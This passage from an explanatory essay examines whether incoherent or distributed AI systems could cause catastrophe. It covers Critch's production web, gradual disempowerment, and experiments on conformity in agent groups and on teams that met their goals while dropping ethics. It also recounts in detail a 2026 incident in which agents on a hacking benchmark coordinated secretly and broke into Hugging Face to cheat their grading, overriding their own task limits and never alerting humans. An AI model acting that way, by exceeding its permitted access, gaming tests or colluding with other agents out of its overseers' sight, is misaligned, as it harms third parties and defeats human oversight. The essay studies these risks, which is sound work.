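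The comparison gives weaker support for a lasting loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and could never realistically regain it. Depending on AI would not be enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Some peoples have lost much of their influence without being wiped out. Kulveit and colleagues mention Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose cultures are flourishing in some ways but remain marginal within modern states. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* says it is plausible, but not probable, that technology will change this.

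No human collective has caused human extinction. This isn't very reassuring, since people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. The record is also short. If nuclear-armed states had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year for 80 years, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving (0.99⁸⁰). But the lack of a precedent isn't evidence of danger either. Human collectives could not kill everyone without killing their own members, whereas an automated system might keep running after the last person died. Anyone arguing that such a system would cause extinction would have to explain how, because no human collective provides an example.

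## How could AI systems with no common goal drift into catastrophe?

A system drifts when changes in its behavior or effects accumulate in a way that none of its parts had as a goal. Drift can be random, with each change equally likely to go either way, or it can tend in one direction.

Suppose a system takes 10,000 steps along a line, each one unit long, and tosses a fair coin before each step to decide between left and right. It typically ends about 100 units from where it started (√10,000), because most of the steps cancel. If the coin is slightly biased, so that 52.5% of the steps go right and 47.5% go left, the average step is 0.05 units to the right, which adds up to 500 units over the whole walk. Chance still typically shifts the endpoint by only about 100 units either way, so the system almost certainly ends far to the right.

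| Steps taken | Typical distance due to chance | Distance due to a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

An observer could hardly tell the loaded coin from the fair one for the first few hundred steps, and by the time the direction is obvious, the system has already moved a long way.

Aimless drift is not always safe. If there is a cliff 500 units away on each side, a walk that follows the fair coin takes an average of 250,000 steps (500²) to reach one, while a walk that follows the loaded coin takes about 10,000. People then have 25 times as long to notice the aimless system and intervene. If the cliffs are only 50 units away, the averages are 2,500 and about 1,000 steps, so direction matters much less when disaster is close.

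### Where a direction can come from

Competition can push firms' separate changes in the same direction. Suppose a rival of the wholesale firm lets its AI agents place large orders without human approval, and wins customers by delivering a day sooner. The wholesaler's managers would prefer to keep human approval, but they care more about keeping their customers, so they drop it too. Other firms follow. Each firm makes the change deliberately, but none of them intended to create an industry in which no human approves large orders.

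Selection can have the same effect even if no manager ever reacts to a rival. Suppose that 1% of all ordering agents have a habit of skipping approval. Firms make more copies of whichever agents earn the most, and as a result the agents with the habit grow 5% more per cycle than the rest. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and multiplies by 1.05 every cycle, so the two groups are equal when

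1.05ᵗ = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 cycles.

After another 94 cycles, 99% of agents have the habit. This can happen without the people who copy the agents knowing about the habit, because they choose which agents to copy by earnings.

How much this matters depends on the length of a cycle and the size of the advantage. If firms copy agents every week, the habit reaches half of the agents in less than two years, but if they copy them every year, it takes most of a century. With an advantage of 0.5% instead of 5%, it takes about 920 cycles. If a regulator imposes a penalty larger than these agents' advantage, the habit becomes rarer, so selection can also favour caution.

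Feedback can make systems with no common goal drift in one direction, when each step makes the next step in that direction easier. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine junior radiologists who learn from scans that an AI has already marked. The juniors learn to see what the AI sees, while their senior colleagues lose skills they no longer practise. Both groups then catch fewer of the AI's errors and confirm more of its suggestions. The AI learns from those confirmations, and independent judgement disappears without anyone in the hospital wanting it to.

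### Critch's production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch put competition at the centre of several stories about human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch notes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than one member not to go.

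His main story, the "production web", goes roughly like this:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that do not use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can eventually operate without any input from outside firms.
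3. One of these firms develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that the firms have harmed anybody.
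5. People realise that what the firms are pursuing is incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the details of the story, but every version ends the same way. In one, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms are spending. But some countries grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. A much faster version takes only a few years and begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency.

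He attributes this to competitive pressure acting as a control loop. Just as a thermostat keeps a room warm whichever window somebody opens, the pressure to produce keeps replacing slower producers with faster ones, whichever job is automated first. He thinks making each AI care about people would help, but that reducing the competitive pressure is arguably necessary too. Some competitive processes are beneficial. He endorses a proposal for firms to compete to supply good regulation, and notes that companies have sometimes raced to adopt higher safety standards.

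The variations clarify the idea but are not independent evidence for it. Critch wrote all of them, so their shared ending shows only that he can imagine several routes to it. The first three steps are also much easier to believe than the last two. Firms do automate to keep up with their rivals, but it is less clear why they would keep producing once production was killing their owners.

### Would AI that serves its owners do this?

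Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend), raised this problem in the comments. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not how they use the proceeds. A firm whose AI really worked for its shareholders would automate, trade and grow as fast as any other. It would then use its wealth as they wanted, which would include keeping them alive. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it as it did to secure electricity for the factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board long before the shortage.

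Critch replied that boards would give up this protection themselves. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to continue. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Each AI does what its owners ask well enough for them to keep using it, but the overall result is something none of the owners wanted.

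Christiano did not accept that such an AI would be aligned. He said that keeping people happy with each decision while moving further and further from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is very close to zero. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what "aligned" means.

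They also disagree about how much growth a firm would sacrifice by looking after people. Christiano thinks it would be very little. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of their income while the average was 99%, their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is smaller, about 31%. On the same assumption, if people who save 99% started with 1% of the wealth and everyone else saved 95%, the first group's wealth would have to double more than 160 times to catch up, which is more growth than any planet could supply.

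Critch argued that people with humane values who want more influence may find it easiest to copy or invest in organisations that pursue only power, which would then spread much faster than differences in saving suggest. He also expected the parts of each society that maximise production to cooperate well with each other. Christiano asked for an example. He pointed out that an American manufacturer would lose money if it gave its best methods to Chinese rivals, so competition should eliminate this kind of cooperation. They ended the exchange without agreeing.

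Another commenter doubted that governments would let this happen. The commenter argued that a few large powers control much of the world's economy and regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction, and that even moderately honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

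Christiano's objection seems right about the last steps of the production web, which require either badly misaligned AI or owners who can no longer give it instructions. It does less to rule out the earlier loss of oversight, since a board can lose track of a company that is still making its members rich. He also doesn't think that every AI catastrophe must be sudden. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites his 2019 description of how misaligned AI could lead to humanity "going out with a whimper".

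### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason why owners might lose control even if each AI does what its operators intend. Most operators are companies, governments and other institutions, which serve people less faithfully than they seem to. People have explicit controls over institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. That influence can disappear even if nobody abolishes a right.

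If AI does most of the work in an economy, people have less to bargain with and, unless they own capital or receive benefits, less to spend. Firms then have more reason to produce for each other, as in the production web. People also make fewer of the decisions about what to build.

Elections might continue even after the state no longer needed people's taxes or service. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elected representatives approve whatever an AI system recommends, so the real decisions happen earlier, inside the system. Officials rush to help when an industry visibly collapses but neglect the slow decline in people's economic role. The scenario is set around 2049, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it.

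Culture could also drift in ways that harm people. Until recently, stories, customs and beliefs could spread only through people, so a custom that ruined all its followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, ideas can spread without doing people any good. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this change would be hard to notice, because people judge culture by preferences that they got from culture. If AI changes those preferences, people may never feel that they have lost anything. This difficulty is real, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because the theory fits contented people as well as angry ones.

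At present, people can use one social system, such as government, to repair another, such as the economy. Low-paid workers can vote for a higher minimum wage, and campaigners can change public opinion until a government has to act, as they did in Britain over the slave trade. Kulveit and colleagues worry that failures in one system could instead spread to the others. Automated firms could spend their wealth on lobbying and advertising. A government that relied on those firms for revenue would hesitate to restrict them. Advertising and AI companions might make the arrangement seem normal, which would weaken demand for reform.

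Such losses level off if each point of influence that people lose in one system leads them to lose less than a point in another. Otherwise, they keep growing until people have little influence left. The same threshold applies to a chain of failures. There seems to be no published estimate of how much influence is lost at each step, and influence is hard to quantify at all.

People can lose control because of AI even if no AI or anything else gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. AI can take away that ability by disrupting the systems people rely on. A farming region that can no longer get seed or fuel through a complicated network of automated suppliers has lost control of its food supply, though no supplier has taken it over. By this definition, people have been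 losing control in lesser ways throughout history, so most losses of control are not catastrophes.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well, and might be unable to stop AI-run institutions from using those resources for something else. They suggest ways to slow the process, such as measuring human influence and limiting AI's influence, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

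### Critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum critique, guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. It asks why people could not deal with the problems as they appear.

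The figure of ten is only a guess, but the point about handing over decisions is a good one. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is usually better off and can still see another doctor. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer reverse it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they can be unable to reverse it even with every legal right to do so, if they have lost the knowledge and organisations they would need to manage without AI. The paper adds that tested fallback systems and retained human expertise can prevent this. So people could deal with many problems as they appear, provided they took those precautions beforehand.

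Others reply that people will own the AI companies, through shares or pension funds, and can tax whatever they do not own. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, answered in an interview with Wilbin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly did not share in the huge new source of wealth that followed. This comparison is better evidence that people would lose relative power than that they would be ruined. Many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations, and most people today would probably accept a similar decline.

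A tax has a related weakness. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax the tokens that AI models process, and that they do so soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The revenue could support people who have lost their jobs. But a state funded by such a tax would need its citizens' work no more than an oil state does, so the tax would protect citizens only as long as they could make the government spend the revenue on them.

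In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said that giving everybody a loyal AI representative might still not be enough to prevent catastrophe, though he was not certain. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might compete to make threats that they could not withdraw. He thought the outcome depended mainly on whether collective action problems, in which everybody would gain from an agreement that nobody can secure alone, get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. Critch and Christiano had disagreed about much the same question four years earlier.

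Jedlička, who complained that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, also thinks they exaggerate how much technology determines what society does. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. What people believe about AI can also change the outcome. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Similarly, a society that expects to lose its influence might ban AI, fight over it or give up well before AI can replace anyone. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but some of the alternatives are violent.

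A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' post presenting the paper wanted more concrete scenarios and more of the empirical claims behind the argument. That criticism still seems fair. The mechanisms are individually plausible, but without numbers nobody can say whether they would overwhelm strikes, elections and new laws.

### Is selection a hidden goal?

These systems may be coherent after all. An economy that moves towards more production no matter who runs it behaves rather like an agent that wants production. If so, the production web is a version of the paperclip story in which the machine is spread over thousands of firms, and it gives no reason to fear systems that really lack a goal.

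Critch advises against treating his processes as agents because he thinks it causes more confusion than it is worth. For readers who still want to, he informally defines a process as an agent running on other agents if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of those agents. The group on its way to the restaurant would meet this definition.

A more useful test here is Dennett's, which is whether ascribing a goal to the process helps predict what it will do. It often does in the short run, but later predictions can be badly wrong. In a fishing fleet, for example, the boats that catch the most fish earn the most, so owners build more boats like them until too few fish are left to breed and the whole fleet goes bankrupt. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible would have stopped earlier. Selection depends on which boats are doing well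 now, so it cannot avoid a loss that comes later and falls on all of them. Unlike a planner, it can also reverse direction as soon as a new tax or rule changes which boats make money.

A system can also drift in one direction while acting very inconsistently. With the loaded coin, 5,250 steps go right and 4,750 go left, so 95% of the steps cancel out. The system's relative coherence is very low, but it still ends up 500 units from where it started.

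If "goal" is defined broadly enough to include any lasting direction, the claim that incoherent AI is safe might still be true, but it would be much less useful. To tell whether a system was incoherent, people would have to find out which agents make money, which ones get copied and what happens to those that hold back. Finding that the agents wanted different things would not be enough.

### What people have observed so far

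Trivedi and colleagues list cases where software that did its own job well caused harm when it interacted with other software or people. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, though the best-known demonstration used a simulated market. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, which recovered most of their losses within the hour. They also cite research on how recommendation algorithms designed to hold people's attention can polarise them, though this effect is more disputed. None of these cases came close to a catastrophe.

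The longer arguments rest on a mixture of observation and reasoning.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Programs that each do their job cause harm together | Observed, on a small scale |
| People lose skills once machines take over | Observed, for example in pilots who rely on autopilot |
| States serve people less when they need them less | Indirect evidence from oil states, with exceptions |
| Competition makes firms remove human oversight until nobody can restore it | Argued |
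| Automated firms thrive without human customers | Argued |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other until people cannot recover | Argued |
| The process ends in extinction | Argued, and the most disputed step |

Researchers have started to look for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, and distinguishes it from the more permanent and pervasive kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It suggests that the first could lead to the second if people working with AI produced work that reflected their values less well, but outcompeted people working alone because they were faster or cheaper. Testing this would mean comparing, over several years, how well each group's work reflects its values and how well that work sells.

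## What have groups of AI agents done so far?

The case for drift rests mostly on argument, but researchers have also begun to test groups of AI agents in controlled experiments. Some groups behaved worse than a single agent, some did better, and many wasted effort. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents, which nobody had set up as a group, attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Following the majority

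In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions. At each step they picked one copy at random, showed it which opinion each of the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose one. The copies exchanged no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps.

When copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 copies started with biological sex classification, nearly every run ended with that position. But copies of the same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, however the group started, and copies of a small Llama model did not get stuck in the majority's starting position on the gender question.

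Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly every case fitted one curve:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

*P* is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion. *m* is the current majority for that opinion, and runs from −1 when no agents support it to 1 when all of them do. *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference for the first opinion. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a weak preference.

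| Agents who support the preferred opinion now | Chance that the next agent supports it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 6% |

Support grows when the chance on the right is higher than the share on the left. This group therefore tends to settle on its preferred opinion if more than about 40% of the agents start there. If fewer do, it tends to get stuck with about 97% supporting the other opinion. With a stronger preference, such as an *h* of 0.3, an agent still has a 12% chance of supporting its preferred opinion when only 10% of the group supports it, so support grows and the group recovers.

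For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a GPT model. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents were gone. In some other cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones would have been enough to switch the group.

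The paper calls an agent "aligned" when it holds its model's default opinion, even on whether cats or dogs are preferable, so a group can stop being "aligned" without becoming dangerous. The agents also had no information except what the others supported, so following the majority was fairly reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that testing agents one at a time does not show what they will do together, but weak evidence that they will do harm.

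Conformity also affects whether a group of agents stays incoherent, because it can make the group far more consistent than its members without a leader or a vote. In the example with the weak preference, an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion 60% of the time, but a group that settles on that opinion supports it about 99% of the time. If the opinion is a good one, this makes the group safer, since a few bad agents can't shift it. But conformity can also unite the group behind something that its members would not have chosen.

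More capable models may conform more to the group. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models tended to follow the majority more closely. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent.

### Teams that met their goals and dropped the rules

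Nobody gave the agents in the experiments above a task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory, worked on the study.

Ten of the tasks asked for business advice, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits, in situations modelled on cases where US regulators had punished companies. Agents with roles like research director or cost analyst emailed each other and wrote one proposal. In the other two tasks, a manager agent divided programming work among coding agents, which approved each other's code. One team had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient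 cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better on the business goals than single agents but worse on ethics. A grader model scored the ethics of each business proposal from 1 to 7, using the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, and single agents averaged 2.92 points higher. Single agents also refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

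Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did that job without considering ethics. Some agents that could see the whole project raised concerns by email, but the other agents ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents that had raised them. On the news task, one coding agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

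In Williamson's model of hierarchies, every handover loses the same fraction of what the people at the top want. These teams instead kept their goal but lost their restraint. This is worse than a loss of control that only makes a team clumsy, because poor coordination made these teams more harmful without making them less effective.

The result does not hold for every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the business tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on the sepsis task from 0.15 to 0.01. On the news task it stayed at 0.14. Teams of GPT-4.1 scored about as badly as single GPT-4.1 agents, and teams of GPT-5 mini were less effective than one agent because they could not send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks where profit and ethics conflict, and they acknowledge that other designs might make teams behave better than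 single agents. The study does show that agents that behave well alone may not behave well as a team.

### Teams that got in their own way

According to the reassuring argument, a crowd of agents will mostly waste its effort. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a fair amount of wasted effort in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with equal computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task. On average, using a team barely changed performance (−0.3%).

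Results varied widely around the average. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. The worst did 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Only one of the three agents did useful work there, while another looked up a recipe that any of them could have found instantly and the third checked supplies that they could all see.

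A plan to seize power would also contain many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the Minecraft result fits the reassuring argument well. But parts of such a plan might be as easy to divide into separate tasks as financial analysis is. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they may have been poor at working together for reasons that training can fix.

The study also estimated how errors grow.

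| Team structure | Extra text processed, compared with one agent | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately and a program joins their answers | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents debate as equals | 263% | 7.8 |
| One agent coordinates the rest | 285% | 4.4 |
| One agent coordinates and the rest also talk | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so the 17 in the top row does not mean that separate agents made 17 times as many mistakes. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The separate agents, for example, failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent. On financial analysis, having a coordinator cut the failure rate from 65% to 37%, so grouping can also make agents considerably more reliable.

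In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers gave the first agent in a team a false statement and counted how many others adopted it. In a chain of agents, the statement spread one step at a time. When an agent heard it from several others at once, the repetitions reinforced each other, similar to the effect of a visible majority in the opinion experiments.

More communication doesn't always produce more dangerous cooperation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a study by Nakamura and others in which agents shared a goal and could talk in private. Private talk sometimes led them to pursue conflicting goals, and the group performed worse. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Großmann also points out that such studies define alignment in different ways, and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they met.

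### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these researchers had decided in advance which agents would interact. In July 2026, however, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each one to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a shared place to leave messages. By 13 July, these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly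 available model.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the method the instructions require. Agents with an impossible task began to look for a way to cheat, so they wanted to know how OpenAI would grade them. Some thought they might find clues in Hugging Face's private data. They broke into its systems on 11 July and reached private databases and code. Most of the agents were preparing for a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI did not use.

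### Coordinators, volunteers and vetoes

The agents divided up the work. The busiest coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE[big], took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but much less of its computing budget left. It then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

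PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack itself. After an agent called JAN183411 got deeper into Hugging Face's systems, it and another agent, LILY, began assigning the others to separate "lanes". Leadership passed from agent to agent, as it does in Critch's example of a group that keeps walking to a restaurant no matter who leads.

The agents also invented conventions for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of work, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked everyone to wait, then found that its work had since been changed. The first agent known to have set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it.

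More surprisingly, many agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others useful information. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and appears to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment.

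Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the limits of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One went ahead after writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another agent refused to take part, and another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

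The best example of effective dissent relied on the group's own rules. An agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset asked the others for consent. One vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. So organisation among agents can spread restraint as well as harm, though in this group it mostly spread harm.

The investigators studied the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They classed 97 as wanting information about the grading, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 as acting on an assignment and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. Most seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help them pass the test.

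### How reliable is this account?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of the text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. They caught it making errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the figures on motives carefully.

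OpenAI also limited the inquiry. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while its own 37-page report covers what came before and after. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

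One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The most important gap is that the inquiry did not cover whether this training explained the agents' behavior. If it did, the incident is less evidence of what separate agents do spontaneously than of what happens when developers train agents to collaborate and then try to keep them apart.

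### A crowd or a team?

The incident supports two opposite conclusions about incoherence. On one view, it shows that a population without a common goal can do serious harm. OpenAI gave the agents different tasks and meant to isolate them, and no person told them to attack anyone. An observer on 7 July would have concluded that the agents were not a single system with a plan, but would have been wrong to infer that they were safe.

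On the other view, the agents caused harm only after they had organised. They failed while they worked alone. The investigators think some of the group's achievements, such as its research into the grading, were probably beyond any single agent of similar ability, however long it ran. About a fifth of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack before one confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and within hours more than 90% were. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and activity fell sharply.

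This second view explains the attack better, although the evidence for it is not conclusive. A single agent found both the login details and the first way in. It was following up a request from the board, but it might have managed some of the break-in alone. The drop on 12 July is also hard to interpret, because so many ordinary agents disappeared along with the coordinators, and the attack had found little that helped with the grading.

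If it is right, it supports the claim that sustained harm takes coordination. But it also makes that claim much less reassuring, because the agents coordinated themselves. They went from the first message on the main board to an attack by hundreds of agents in under three days. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and new agents began leaving each other messages again within about a day of the new tests starting. An incoherent system can therefore become coherent within a week.

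The board also made up for a weakness of individual agents. Each agent had a limited budget and would eventually stop, but its notes, tools and half-finished plans stayed where others could find them. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier ones had invented. It is much less reassuring that an agent loses track of its task after a day if another agent can continue the work.

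However, these agents were unusually easy to unite. Most were copies of one model, many faced the same obstacle, and none lost anything when another passed its test. The ten thousand trading agents imagined earlier, half pushing a price up and half pushing it down, would have far less reason to cooperate. The hypothetical wholesaler's agents are somewhere in between. Its buying and pricing agents get in each other's way, but if a slow approval rule made them all miss their targets, they would all benefit from getting around it. Nobody knows how much conflict of interest it takes to stop agents from cooperating, and neither the incident nor the experiments tested this.

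### How far is this from catastrophe?

Groups of AI agents have so far been a very long way from causing a catastrophe. The experimental teams produced opinions, business proposals and code for simulated tasks, and nobody put the proposals into practice. The Hugging Face attack was real, but the damage the investigators describe is the theft of login details and unauthorized access to one company's private data and code. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and on budgets OpenAI set. Something outside their control, probably an external process, ended many of their runs, and they could not restart themselves. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

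The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take anything over. The investigators found plenty of reasoning about getting past automated security checks but very little about hiding from people, and no sign that the agents treated continuing to run as a goal in itself. To cause a lasting loss of human control, a group of agents would have to keep itself supplied with computing power while people tried to shut it down. That is far harder than breaking into a company that does not yet know it is under attack.

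The incident is alarming mainly because OpenAI, according to Fortune, did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. One of the investigators called the episode "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse if their task had seemed to require it.

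## Is a fragmented system harder to predict?

OpenAI chose the model, task and budget of every agent that attacked Hugging Face, but it did not know what the agents were doing together. People tend to have the opposite problem with a single capable agent that has one goal, because they may foresee what it will achieve but not how.

Anyone who could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. According to the Arbital article *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program becomes more powerful, people become more sure that it will win but less sure of its next move.

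*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure of the next move in both cases, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the spectator missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

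People could expect to beat an incoherent AI without predicting any of its moves if it resembled RandomBlue, but the parts of a distributed system don't usually act at random. A third player might consist of sixteen strong chess programs that control one piece each, with a random draw deciding which of them moves next. Each program has its own goal. The queen's program is designed to capture as much as possible, for example, and the rooks' programs are designed to keep the rooks safe. A spectator who had studied all sixteen could predict fairly well what each would do with its turn and still have little idea who would win. The programs might block each other until a beginner beat them, or they might capture so many pieces that they won without a plan.

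Predicting what a coherent agent will achieve also requires knowing something about its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they chose it, but developers may not know the goal of a more general AI. A predictable result can also be bad. Most people who played Deep Blue, for example, could expect to lose.

### Would incoherence be obvious?

Sohl-Dickstein expected an AI's incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. He is partly right, because anyone can run an agent several times on the same task and see whether the answers differ.

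However, people can know that a system is erratic without knowing what harm it will do, and its worst failures may be too rare to appear in tests. Suppose the wholesale firm runs an agent in 3,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

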